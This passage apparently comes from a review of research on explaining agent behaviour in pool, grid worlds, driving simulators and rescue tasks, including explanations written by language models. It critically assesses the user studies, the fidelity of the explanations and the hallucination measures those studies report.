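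Language models are poor at predicting where balls will go, so CueTip uses a simulator for the physics. The simulator records three kinds of event: two balls collide, a ball hits a cushion, or a ball falls into a pocket. A shot might be recorded as "cue ball hits blue, blue hits a cushion, blue falls into the left bottom pocket". The list leaves out speed, spin and exact positions.

The language model first proposes several sequences of events that would satisfy the request. A search program then tries different speeds, angles and points of contact until it finds shots whose simulated events resemble those sequences. The system scores each shot on 29 rules taken from a pool textbook. Under these rules, for example, longer shots count as harder, and shots that leave the opponent in a difficult position count as more valuable. A small neural network uses the scores to estimate the chance of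 winning, and the system adjusts the shots to improve this estimate while keeping to the requested style and difficulty. Finally, the language model receives the best shot, its events and its rule scores, and explains the shot's advantages and drawbacks.

CueTip's network learned to estimate winning chances from simulated games played by existing pool programs, not through RL. But CueTip does explain a choice, which ESPRIT does not, and its explanations are more likely to be faithful than the Frogger rationales because they draw on the same rule scores as the choice itself. However, the language model is given how strongly each rule applies to the shot but not how much that rule affected the network's estimate, so it could emphasize a rule that hardly mattered.

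Memery and colleagues tested whether the language model could judge how far each rule applied, on a seven-level scale. Its answers were off by an average of 0.43 levels when its input included the rule scores, and by 1.95 levels when it didn't. This improvement is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because the instructions also included the conversion from scores to levels, so the model mostly had to look up the answer.

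In the user study, 100 people each watched 20 animated shots and rated the quality of the accompanying explanation from 1 to 7. Some explanations came from CueTip, and others came from the same language model given the rules in words but not the scores.

| Viewer's experience of pool | CueTip | Without rule scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.83 | 4.32 |
| Low | 5.22 | 4.61 |
| High | 5.24 | 4.13 |

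The comparison isolates the effect of the scores on people's ratings well. The gap was widest among experienced players, who were presumably best at noticing when an explanation misjudged a shot. But the viewers did not play pool in the study, so it provides no evidence that CueTip improves anyone's game. The paper reports win rates only for programs. For instance, one version of CueTip won 59% of its games against PoolMaster, the tournament-winning program it had learned from.

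### Discovering the events automatically

CueTip's designers chose its three kinds of event by hand. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) instead use a language model to write programs that detect events in pool, PHYRE and a related puzzle game. A person or a language model supplies short labels, such as "bounce", "rolling object" or "wedged". For each label, a language model writes many small programs and keeps modifying the best ones. One program for "bounce" detects an object that was moving down and is now moving up.

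No one marks the correct answers by hand. A program scores well if it gives similar results for simulations in which the objects move similarly, and if it detects something that the existing programs miss. It loses points for being long or slow. Memery and Subr warn that a program with a high score can still be physically wrong. Some programs reported a change of speed when an object had only changed position. To reduce such errors, Memery and Subr combine programs from ten runs into a library of 12 patterns for each game.

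A bounce is listed as a pattern whether or not it contributed to the result, so the language model that writes the summary has to identify which events were pivotal. The method needs far less human labor than ESPRIT, but it omits ESPRIT's selection of necessary events, which was probably the most useful part for a person trying to solve a puzzle.

Memery and Subr had 100 people watch videos of simulations and rate a written summary of each from 1 to 7 for accuracy. Viewers could pause and rewind, and a guide told them to look for wrong colors, shapes, positions and orders of events. The viewers gave higher ratings to summaries based on the patterns than to those a language model wrote from images alone. It made no significant difference whether a person or a language model had supplied the labels.

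Asking viewers about accuracy is better than asking about general quality, because they could check the text against the video. Errors can also matter to a player. In what appear to be three summaries of one PHYRE run, the image-only version describes the red ball hitting a jar, which then pushes the green bar, while both pattern-based versions describe the ball touching the bar itself. A player who believed the wrong summary would aim at the wrong object. The ratings don't measure whether this happens, because the viewers did not try the puzzles.

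Memery and Subr had language models attempt tasks from *DeepPHY*, a collection of physics games that Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) assembled for testing models that process both images and text. The models had up to ten attempts at each task and received feedback either as images or as a list of detected patterns. With the patterns, the success rate of one of the largest models tested rose from 13% to about 22% on PHYRE and from 49% to about 87% on pool. Descriptions of events can therefore help a reader do the task, at least when the reader is a language model. The same comparison could be run with people, using the videos and summaries that Memery and Subr already had.

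## Predicting the agent: text compared with decision trees and other displays

A diagram or a few lines of code can contain exactly the same rules as a written description of a policy, and might give people a better idea of what the agent will do next. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) compared four ways of presenting one policy for a simulated self-driving car. People predicted the car's behavior best with a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which every route ends in an action. However, they rated one of the text versions as more useful than the tree.

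### One policy in four formats

The car drives on a three-lane highway, changing lanes and speed to get through the traffic. Its policy is a decision tree with three levels of questions and eight endings. Each participant saw this policy as a diagram, a program of if-else statements, a paragraph called the basic text, or a modified text with simpler wording and indented lines. All four contain the rules that the car follows, so they have equal fidelity, and differences in people's predictions should come from the presentation.

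The policy apparently came from a person rather than from RL. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the study, describes how people on Mechanical Turk designed 200 highway policies by filling an empty tree with conditions and actions. The researchers took the study's policy from this collection. It stands in for learned policies, which their system can also convert into trees.

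Such an agent uses a differentiable decision tree, in which the answer to each question is a number between 0 and 1 instead of a strict yes or no:

D = σ[α(p · x − c)]

Here x is the list of measurements that describe the traffic, p gives each measurement a weight, and c is the threshold for the weighted total. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply the answer switches from no to yes. A small change in p or c changes the answer only slightly, so an RL algorithm can improve the tree gradually.

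After training, the system makes α so large that every answer becomes a plain yes or no. It keeps only the measurement with the largest weight in each question and the most probable action at each ending, and a template turns the resulting tree into sentences. This makes the tree readable but can change the policy. In an example from the 2022 paper, a question tests whether 0.6 times one measurement plus 0.5 times another is greater than 0, while the simplified question tests only the first measurement. If the measurements are 0.4 and −0.6, the total is −0.06, so the original answer leans towards no, but the simplified answer is yes. The explanation is accurate if the agent acts on the simplified tree, but not if it keeps using the original one.

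### Better predictions with the tree, better ratings for the text

Tambwekar and Gombolay recruited 231 people online. Each person watched the car drive for a minute and then saw four eight-second clips. After each clip, they picked the car's next moves from five options and rated their confidence. They then answered the same four questions while viewing one of the explanations, and filled in a questionnaire about the "explainable agent".

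One of the measures combined accuracy with confidence:

score = Σ c(after) · δ(after) − Σ c(before) · δ(before)

For each question, δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence c ranges from 0.2 (not confident at all) to 1 (extremely confident). The score ranges from −8 to 8. A person who went from extremely confident and wrong on all four questions to extremely confident and right on all four would score 8.

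| Measure | Comparison | Estimated difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, out of 4 | Tree above modified text | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| Correct predictions, out of 4 | Tree above basic text | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| Score with confidence | Tree above modified text | 2.52 | 0.56 |
| Score with confidence | Program above modified text | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Perceived usefulness | Modified text above tree | 29.1 | 12.5 |
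| Perceived usefulness | Modified text above program | 47.6 | 12.5 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, and more than one extra correct prediction out of four is a large gain. The usefulness figures are harder to interpret because the researchers transformed the ratings before analyzing them, so 29.1 is not a number of questionnaire points. The evidence that people preferred the text is weaker than the evidence that the tree helped them more, because 29.1 is 2.3 times its standard error, while the tree's advantage over the modified text in correct predictions is 3.4 times its standard error.

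The preference for text was also narrower than Tambwekar and Gombolay's conclusion that people found text more usable than trees and programs. The only significant difference they report between the tree and a text is in perceived usefulness. People rated the tree and both texts easier to use than the program, and trust did not differ significantly between the formats. The usefulness questions asked whether using the agent would be useful or improve the person's performance, not whether the explanation had helped with the predictions, so someone could predict well with the tree and still see little use for the agent.

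Nobody answered the questions a second time without an explanation. The study therefore compares the formats with one another, but it doesn't show that reading either text was better than watching the clip again.

The paper also reports that people with little computer science experience scored 2.16 points higher with the modified text than with the tree. This can hardly be right. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience. To produce the overall result, the tree would have had to give those 46 an advantage of about 21 points, but two people's scores can differ by at most 16. The figure probably measures how the tree's advantage changes with experience. If so, trees help people with computer science experience more than they help others, which is plausible, but the paper does not show that people with little experience do better with text.

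### Contrasting the agent's path with the user's

A decision tree gives the rule behind an action but not the rewards that make the rule worth following. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that relates an agent's choice to nearby sources of reward. Mark Riedl, a co-author, had previously worked on the Frogger rationales.

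A low Q-value doesn't show whether a route is bad because of a pit or because it is long. The system therefore trains an extra network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. Each predictor learns from the same steps as the agent but receives only the rewards from its own source, and it ignores whether they are positive or negative. It learns to estimate

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

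where r_c is the reward from source c and the other symbols mean the same as in Q-learning. In the grid with the key and the door, entering the pit costs 20 points. With γ = 0.9, the pit's predictor would give 20 to a move into the pit, 18 to a move that ends right next to it and 16.2 to a move that ends two steps away. Its values therefore measure how close the agent is to the pit.

To get an explanation, the user suggests a different action, as in "Why didn't it go up?" The system then simulates two paths, one where the agent follows its policy throughout and one where it takes the user's action first and then returns to its policy. The system averages each predictor's values along each path, and a template produces a sentence about any source for which the averages differ. One explanation said that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and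 that "going up feels safer".

The agent does not use the influence predictors to choose its actions, so Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well they matched its behavior. The agent chose the action with the best combined values 72% of the time, and more than 90% of the time in states where an influence was especially strong. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that an obstacle was the reason for a choice. The predictor for an obstacle estimates what would happen if the agent headed straight for it, which a trained agent would not do. If moves never go wrong, passing next to a pit is safe, and the agent may have chosen a different route only because it was shorter.

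In the user study, 81 people looked at three grids in turn and predicted whether the agent would go up or down to reach a green square. After the first prediction, the software set which colored shapes were dangerous so that everyone's prediction was wrong. The same shapes stayed dangerous in the other two grids. Participants then saw the correct answer, in most cases with an explanation. Some saw an experiential explanation, some a heat map of the agent's estimated rewards, and some the average Q-values of the two paths.

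| What people saw | Both later predictions right | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 18 of 21 | 86% |
| Average Q-values | 14 of 21 | 67% |
| Heat map | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Correct answer only | 11 of 20 | 55% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant. According to the abstract, people predicted better with experiential explanations than with other standard types, but the groups were too small to show that. People also gave the experiential explanations the highest average ratings on everything except trust, so the explanations they liked most in this study also went with the best predictions.

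Alabdulkarim and colleagues built a second version for Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 influence predictors for things such as collecting iron or losing health. For this version, they report only that the predictors' combined values matched the agent's own with an average error of 3.13%. They give no results from people.

### Text that contains the answer

The experiential explanations may have helped mainly because they identified the dangerous shapes, rather than because they were written as sentences. The predictions depended on which shapes were dangerous, and people couldn't tell this from average Q-values of 9.85 and 9.69. A red outline around the dangerous shapes might have worked just as well.

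Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) compared two kinds of text in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* and also found that the content of the explanation mattered. They studied teams of simulated robots in which each robot has its own policy and sees only nearby squares. The robots do not share a clock, so the order of their tasks can vary between runs and is sometimes impossible to determine.

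The system simulates many runs and draws a diagram of each, with an arrow between two tasks only if their order is clear from the robots' records. An algorithm from logic then finds the shortest set of conditions that separates the situations in which the robots completed a task from those in which they did not. A template turns these conditions into text, using "must" for definite conditions and "may" where the order of tasks is unclear. For example, two robots can complete task C only if task A is complete, and task B may need to be complete too. For comparison, the researchers applied an older method to each robot separately and merged the results, which produced only definite conditions.

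Twenty-one people used both kinds of text to answer questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it, and what happens afterwards. They answered more questions of all three types correctly with the new text. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 2.16, 2.96 and 2.69, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. They also rated the new text higher on all seven scales, including satisfaction and trust.

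These effects are very large, but some of the questions came close to testing only reading comprehension. One explanation listed the tasks that would or might come after a robot checked the stairs, and people had to say which tasks could come next. The older method left out the tasks that might come next, so its readers could not have found the full answer in the text. The "why not" questions were more demanding because people read why a robot had failed at a task on one map and then had to judge whether it would succeed on another.

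Completeness can also make a text unreadable. The study used a search-and-rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks, but in a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the system's answer to a "when" question contained 153 conditions, all uncertain.

### Reading effort and the type of question

The tree may have beaten the texts in the highway study because it takes less effort to read. Both texts were complete, so missing information can't explain the difference. Someone using the tree answers three questions and can ignore the other branches, whereas someone using a text has to find the right rule among those for all eight endings. The program's layout also makes the branches easy to see, and people scored higher with it than with the modified text, even though most had no computer science experience. But the modified text had indented lines too, so layout can't be the full explanation.

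If people have trouble finding the right rule, a text about only the relevant branch should work better. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action better with a text that a language model wrote from one path through a decision tree than with a template text or no explanation.

*Why?* (2021) compares a visual interface called PolicyExplainer with text explanations. Participants rated the visual explanations as easier to understand, and in several trials they gave up on the text because it was too long and difficult.

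Results also depend on which questions participants have to answer. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so knowing the next one may reveal little about its overall plan. They suggest also asking about sub-goals, such as whether a soldier in a game is heading for the nearest bridge, although researchers might have to label these by hand.

When Towers and colleagues asked 100 people to identify the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent, the type of explanation made a large difference:

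| Explanation | Goals identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Text and graph of the rewards it expects | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% |

The sentence about the next action contains very little information about the agent's goal, and people who read it identified the goal little more often than the 25% expected from guessing. It would, however, be a perfect answer to "What will it do next?" The text and graph of expected rewards worked well only for the agent that earned the most by losing a life quickly. People identified its goal 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only agent that expected negative rewards.

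Participants in the highway study had to predict the car's next few moves, which a decision tree specifies. If they had been asked what the car gains from changing lanes, a one-sentence explanation might have helped them more than the tree.

### Ratings as a guide to accuracy

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. With the sentence about the next action, people were less accurate when they were more confident.

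Boggess and colleagues found something similar in another study, in which 20 people answered questions about summaries of a whole team's behavior. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries, which combined a table of robots and tasks with written rules about task order, and 3.1 with a separate flow chart for each robot. Although people were told their scores before they rated the summaries, they rated the two kinds about the same, except that they found the new ones slightly more complete. The researchers suspect that people liked the flow charts because the layout was familiar.

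In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) compared the widest range of explanations, with 286 people in eight groups. Participants answered commonsense questions about imaginary people, with suggestions from a virtual assistant that was right on 9 of the 14 main questions. Seven of the groups also saw a reason for each suggestion, which the researchers had prepared by hand. The study did not involve RL or ask people to predict an agent.

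People rated the assistant's explanations and suggestions on 30 statements, for a maximum of 210 points. Counterfactual explanations, which described how the situation would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right, averaged 177. Template sentences averaged 170, decision trees 164, no explanation 158 and tables of probabilities 145. The tables scored significantly lower than every other type of explanation, but the difference between template sentences and decision trees was not significant.

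However, the eight groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time taken or how often they followed the assistant's suggestions. People who gave higher ratings were slightly more accurate, but the correlation of 0.15 is far too weak to justify choosing an explanation by its ratings. The group without explanations still saw the suggestions, so it served as an action-only control. None of the seven kinds of explanation had a detectable benefit over the suggestions alone, though with only about 36 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small one.

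### Predicting a car and driving it

Silva and colleagues measured how well people did a task themselves. In the other studies, people answered questions about agents but never drove the car, led the robots or played Ms. Pac-Man, so their predictions are weak evidence about whether explanations help users.

To predict what the highway car will do, a person has to know how its policy behaves, including its mistakes. Some participants had seen the same policy end in a crash in the opening video, and the possible answers included "maintain speed and crash into the car ahead". Someone who correctly picks that answer understands the car, but would need to act differently if they were driving. They would also have to come up with an action without a list of five options, and carry it out in time.

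Knowing how to do a task well can even make an agent harder to predict. When people in the Ms. Pac-Man study saw the sentence about the next action, they chose surviving as the agent's goal in 144 of 400 guesses and losing a life in 86, although each was the correct answer in 100 cases. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that the agent had a sensible goal.

A decision tree might still teach the task well if the agent's policy is good, since a learner could follow it like a set of instructions. But the learner would have to remember the rules without the tree and know which ones were worth copying, and a prediction test doesn't measure either ability.

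## Search and rescue, driving and grid worlds: explanations written by language models

A large language model can draw on general knowledge about games, traffic and rescue work, so researchers no longer need to collect people's remarks for each new task, as they did for Frogger. But the model lacks information about the particular agent, so researchers first turn the agent's behavior into a written record, and the model bases its explanation on that.

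Errors can enter at either step. Suppose someone builds a record of the agent in the grid with the key and the door, using only runs that began with the door locked. The record might contain the rule "if the door is locked, go to the key". This rule fits every recorded move but misdescribes the agent, which would fetch the key even if the door were open. A language model that repeats the rule accurately will still produce a false explanation. If the model instead adds a reason that the record doesn't support, such as avoiding the pit, the mistake is a hallucination.

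### From a decision tree to a sentence

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, made the record from a decision tree. Their two agents, a medic and an engineer, search 20 rooms for victims after a disaster. Only the medic can rescue victims, but some may be hidden by rubble that only the engineer can remove. Neither agent knows what is in a room until one of them has been there.

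The system trains a decision tree to choose the same actions as the agent. In later versions, the tree also takes control during training. Its mistakes lead to situations the agent would have avoided, and it learns what the agent would have done in them. To explain an action, the system works down the tree from the top, answering each question for the current situation, and lists the answers. A template turns the list into short statements. The system puts these into a prompt for GPT-4, a language model from 2023, along with the action, a description of the task and three worked examples.

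One of the worked examples contains 32 statements. Most rule something out, such as rubble in room (0, 1) or the engineer being in room (3, 2). Only two are about rubble that is present, in rooms (3, 4) and (2, 2). The engineer then moves east to room (1, 2). In the matching explanation, which a human expert wrote to show GPT-4 what to produce, the engineer seems to be looking for rubble and may be heading for room (2, 2) to remove it. The explanation condenses the 32 statements into one likely goal, which a template could not easily do.

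*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, the 2025 paper on the system, reports how often the tree chose the same action as the agent over 5,000 runs. The agents behaved in one of three ways. Search-first agents explored every room before clearing rubble or rescuing anyone, rescue-first agents dealt with rubble and victims as they found them, and fixed-route agents ignored both and moved in a set pattern.

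| Agent | Search first | Rescue first | Fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 87.7% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Engineer | 82.9% | 96.4% | 100% |

The researchers wrote the rules for these behaviors by hand instead of training the agents with RL. This let them compare each explanation with the agent's real goal, which they could not have known for a trained network. The trees were less accurate in two other games, at 77.9% for a version of Pac-Man and 75.0% for BabyAI, a grid world where the agent has to reach a red ball.

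The system explains an action only when the tree and the agent agree, to avoid explaining an action the agent didn't take. Even when they agree, the tree may choose the action for a different reason than the agent. The rule also leaves about one in six of the search-first engineer's actions unexplained, and those could well be the puzzling ones a user would ask about.

Users of the 2023 version could also ask follow-up questions. In one exchange, GPT-4 explained that a medic had moved east to get closer to an unexplored room. The user asked why it had not considered the victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 answered that the victim was missing from its list, so either the observation had failed to include the victim or the medic had not taken the victim into account. Another possibility is that the victim mattered to the agent and the tree left that out. In a study with five people, participants mostly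 found follow-up questions helpful when the agents unexpectedly searched first, and unhelpful when the agents behaved as expected.

### The assumption that agents rescue first

A second paper from the same year, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), compared the explanations GPT-4 wrote when given the path through the tree, a sample of the agent's states and actions, or only the current state. The researchers checked by hand whether each explanation identified the agent's behavior. The hardest cases were ambiguous ones, in which a search-first agent and a rescue-first agent would make the same move now but different moves later.

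| Behavior | Path through the tree | Sampled states and actions | Current state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first, ambiguous cases | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search first, ambiguous cases | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 apparently answered as if a rescue agent would rescue people as soon as it could. Its answers were right when the agent did so and almost never right otherwise. A reader who saw only explanations of rescue-first agents would think GPT-4 understood those agents quite well.

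The path clearly helped, but less of the benefit came from its content than the comparison suggests. GPT-4 received the path as English sentences and the other two records as rows of zeros and ones. Also, only the published instructions for the path include a warning that the agent may not be making optimal decisions. That warning should make GPT-4 less likely to assume that everyone rescues first.

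Even when given the path, GPT-4 often missed details. When search-first agents were heading for a distant room, it identified their overall strategy 90% of the time but their exact destination only 25%.

The researchers also had GPT-4 predict the agent's next action from the explanation GPT-4 had written. With the sampled states, it predicted the fixed-route agents' next move correctly 65% of the time but never gave the right reason. It detected the north-south pattern of movement but not that the agents were following a set route. People could also pass a prediction test without understanding why an agent acts as it does.

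Zhang and colleagues measured hallucination by counting factual errors and incorrect assumptions in 30 explanations for each kind of record. Explanations based on the path contained significantly fewer than those based on sampled states or on no record of past behavior. For fixed-route agents, sampled states led to more factual errors than no record, because GPT-4 made fewer claims when it had less information. A low hallucination rate is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is good, since a vague explanation contains few claims that could be false.

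### Predicting the next move

In the first user study, 32 people compared pairs of explanations for ten actions and chose the more helpful one in each pair. They significantly preferred GPT-4's explanations to template sentences made directly from the path, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's. The template sentences often listed what a room did not contain, which was accurate but rarely helpful.

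The 2025 study tested understanding as well as preference. Its 29 participants, mainly college students, watched an animation of the agents and predicted the next move. They then read one of four explanations and predicted again. A language model wrote two of the explanations, one from the path and one from sampled states. The third came from a template, and a human expert wrote the fourth.

People predicted significantly better with the path-based explanation than with the template, the explanation from sampled states, or no explanation. The paper reports odds ratios of 4.0, 14.2 and 18.1, but matches them to the comparisons differently in the main text and the appendix. From a 50% success rate, an odds ratio of 4.0 would mean a rise to 80%, and one of 14.2 a rise to 93%, so the effect is large either way.

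However, the explanations nearly contained the answer. Participants were asked to predict the next move from the text, and someone who reads that the engineer is heading for rubble two rooms to the east can guess that it will go east again. The test therefore mostly measured whether the text identified the right destination. Participants never had to predict what the agent would do in a new situation without an explanation.

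People's prediction accuracy did not differ significantly between the language model's explanations and the human expert's. This is weak evidence that the explanations were equally good, because the comparison rests on 16 cases in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not. The reported p-value corresponds to a 10 to 6 split of those cases.

The ranking by preference was different. People liked the human expert's explanations significantly better than the path-based ones. They had no significant preference between the path-based explanations and those from sampled states, although the path-based ones had helped them predict much better. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation from sampled states did not match the agent's strategy, but they still liked it as much or more because it could have been right for another agent.

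Participants also marked anything in the explanations that they thought was wrong. Their marks were not significantly related to the real hallucinations, and the researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect them. But the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.3, which would mean that people did worse than chance, to about 10, which would mean that they detected hallucinations well.

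The participants were all observers who didn't direct the medic or the engineer, so the studies don't show whether the explanations would help anyone rescue more people.

### Asking a driving simulator "what if"

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model collects its own evidence after someone asks a question, whereas a decision tree has to be built beforehand. AXIS explains the behavior of simulated cars. The cars plan their routes with search algorithms and have not learned to drive through RL, but the method needs only a simulator that can predict how they would behave.

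AXIS builds on a theory that people choose causes by imagining similar situations and looking for the factor that correlates with the outcome across them. For example, when a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to blame the alcohol more than the tree. AXIS generates these similar situations with a simulator. The language model can query what a car was doing at a certain time, add or remove a car, or make a car do something else. Each manoeuvre has a name, such as changing lanes or stopping, so the model does not have to process long lists of steering angles.

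In one example, a user asks why car 0 moved to the left lane. The system then goes through these rounds:

| Request to the simulator | Result | The model's interim conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What was car 1 doing? | It was changing lanes to the right | It was moving into car 0's lane |
| Remove car 1 | Car 0 stays in its lane | Car 0 was responding to car 1 |
| Make car 0 stay in its lane | Both cars continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and efficient |
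| What was car 2 doing? | It was giving way | It had no influence |

The final explanation is that car 0 changed lanes because car 1 had moved into its path and slowed car 0 down. GPT-4.1, given the initial information but no simulator, wrote that car 1 had moved ahead and created space. This explanation is plausible but gets the cause backwards, as the second simulation in the table shows.

This record is better evidence about causes than a decision tree, because the simulator changes one thing and runs the cars' own planning algorithms again. For a real car, the simulator would only approximate how other drivers react, and its errors would carry over into the record. The language model can also misuse an accurate record. At one point, Llama 3.3 tested removing an unrelated car and based its next explanation only on that result, ignoring its earlier findings. Its explanations mostly recovered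 a round later.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten scenarios with up to five cars. Five scenarios had ordinary traffic, two had a driver who behaved irrationally, and three had a car hidden from view. AXIS identified the main causes in all the ordinary scenarios. With irrational drivers, the models mostly ignored the strange behavior, apparently because they assumed that everyone follows the rules of the road, and they never ran a simulation in which a car behaved irrationally. They also struggled with hidden cars, even though their instructions included that possibility. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it assumed that rescue agents rescue first, but here the models could have used the simulator to test their assumption.

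### One language model judges another

Claude 3.5, a language model that had not written any of the explanations, scored them in place of human users. It rated their correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing them with an expert's account. It also used them to predict where a car was going and what it would do next.

| Model | Correctness, alone → AXIS | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
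| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without any explanation, Claude correctly predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. Goal predictions were therefore about as accurate with explanations from the models alone as with no explanation.

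The gains from AXIS are smaller than they look. All the percentages in the table fit a total of 22 questions, so an improvement from 59% to 73% means three more correct answers. The comparison of correctness scores is also biased toward AXIS. AXIS ran for about five rounds on average and produced an explanation after each one. Gyevnár and colleagues report the explanation that Claude scored highest for correctness and preference, whereas a real user would get the last one. Each model on its own got one attempt, so some of AXIS's advantage probably comes from choosing the best of several explanations.

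Claude's preferences were less favorable to AXIS. On a combined score for satisfaction, completeness, detail and trust, AXIS clearly helped only one model, DeepSeek-V3, and lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and Llama by about 0.4 points. Claude's comments often criticized explanations for lacking exact times or distances, which might not matter to people. The experiment didn't measure people's ratings, predictions or driving, and Gyevnár and colleagues call for a study with people.

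AXIS answers questions about why a car did something, but users may also want to know which measurements influenced an action or what reward the agent expects. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose an explanation tool for each question. The RL agent it explains controls the pumps in a system of four water tanks. If a user asks why the agent doesn't simply switch the pumps on and off, the system writes a program for that policy, simulates it and compares the results. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions when its instructions included examples. No users took part in the evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the answers help an operator.

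### Summarizing a whole policy

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes SySLLM, which summarizes an agent's general behavior instead of explaining one action. The agents it summarizes learned through RL, except for two that acted at random for comparison. Most act in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, and the others act in Crafter.

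After each step, fixed rules produce a caption that describes what the agent sees, such as a locked door ahead and a key to the left, and the action it chose, such as moving forward. The system collects the captions and rewards from 50 runs of each MiniGrid agent or five runs of each Crafter agent into a record, which it passes to GPT-4 Turbo with a description of the task. If the record is too long, as it was for Crafter, the model summarizes it in parts and then summarizes the summaries.

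The language model writes a different summary each time, so SySLLM generates several. It converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists, and selects the summary with the median distance from that average. Admoni and colleagues reason that summaries near the average are too general and those far from it are too specific. This may filter out an unusual summary, but not a mistake that most of the summaries share.

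In one MiniGrid task, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. One agent had a wide view. According to its summary, it turns toward the nearest key or door and usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps. It did in fact average about 20 steps, and it succeeded 93% of the time. Another agent could see only a three-by-three area. According to its summary, it follows the wall on its right and reacts only to nearby objects. A person could learn something from either summary, including a method for searching a room.

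To check SySLLM's summaries, six graduate students with experience in RL watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split all the summaries into separate claims and compared them, counting a partial match as half. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' claims. The students also judged the SySLLM claims they had not made themselves. Counting these judgments, 84% of SySLLM's claims were correct.

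Admoni and colleagues take this as a sign of minimal hallucination, which is generous. The experts did not approve about one claim in six, and nearly one in four for the agent that had to avoid moving obstacles. Some of the rejected claims may have been true of the recorded runs but not visible in a two-minute video. Some of the approved claims may have been false but sounded right. The experts did not check the claims against the captions, so the scores don't distinguish mistakes in the captions from mistakes by the language model.

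All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent crossing a room with walls frequently checked for walls in its path. The agent receives its whole field of view at every step and has no action for checking, so the claim describes a human habit. The paper also lists a claim that the agent in a world with lava "jumps gap consistently". Admoni and colleagues count the agent's 100% success rate as evidence for this, but agents in MiniGrid can't jump, so this one must have walked through the gap. The wording may only be careless, but the success rate shows only that the agent reached its goal, not how it got there.

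The summary of the random agent in Crafter criticizes it for failing to learn from past failures, as if it had a poor strategy, but the agent chose every action at random. The summary also calls the agent's behavior predictable. The experts gave this summary the highest score for correctness, 93%. Its claims fit what the agent visibly did, such as repeatedly trying to make tools without the materials, but it could lead a developer to try to fix a strategy that did not exist.

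### Preferred to video, but no better for recognizing an agent

Admoni and colleagues then compared the text summaries with highlight videos, which show moments when the choice of action matters most. The 192 participants watched two minutes of an agent trying to unlock the door, then saw and rated both the summaries and the videos. The summaries received higher ratings on all eight questions, and 75.5% of participants preferred them.

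People clearly preferred the text, though the comparison was a little unfair to the highlights. They had already watched two minutes of the same agent, so another video gave them more of the same, while the text offered something new. One participant liked the text because it explained why the agent sometimes turned corners at random. But the language model had only a record of observations, actions and rewards, which didn't include the agent's reasons for turning, so its explanation was at best a well-informed guess.

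In the second task, people saw either a text or highlights and had to pick the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. However, people who read the text were significantly more confident for the short-sighted agent.

This test is fairer to the reader than asking for the next move, because a summary cannot simply contain the answer. It also shows that people can strongly prefer text without being better at recognition when they use it. As in the other studies, nobody measured how well people did the task themselves. The unlocking task could easily have been turned into a game, with some people reading the summary of the successful agent before playing and others watching its highlights.

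### Turning an explanation back into rules

Ratings and expert judgments give only indirect evidence of fidelity. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, propose a more direct test, in which a program follows the explanation and the researchers compare its actions with the agent's. For example, if the explanation is that the agent turns left whenever an obstacle is near, the program does the same.

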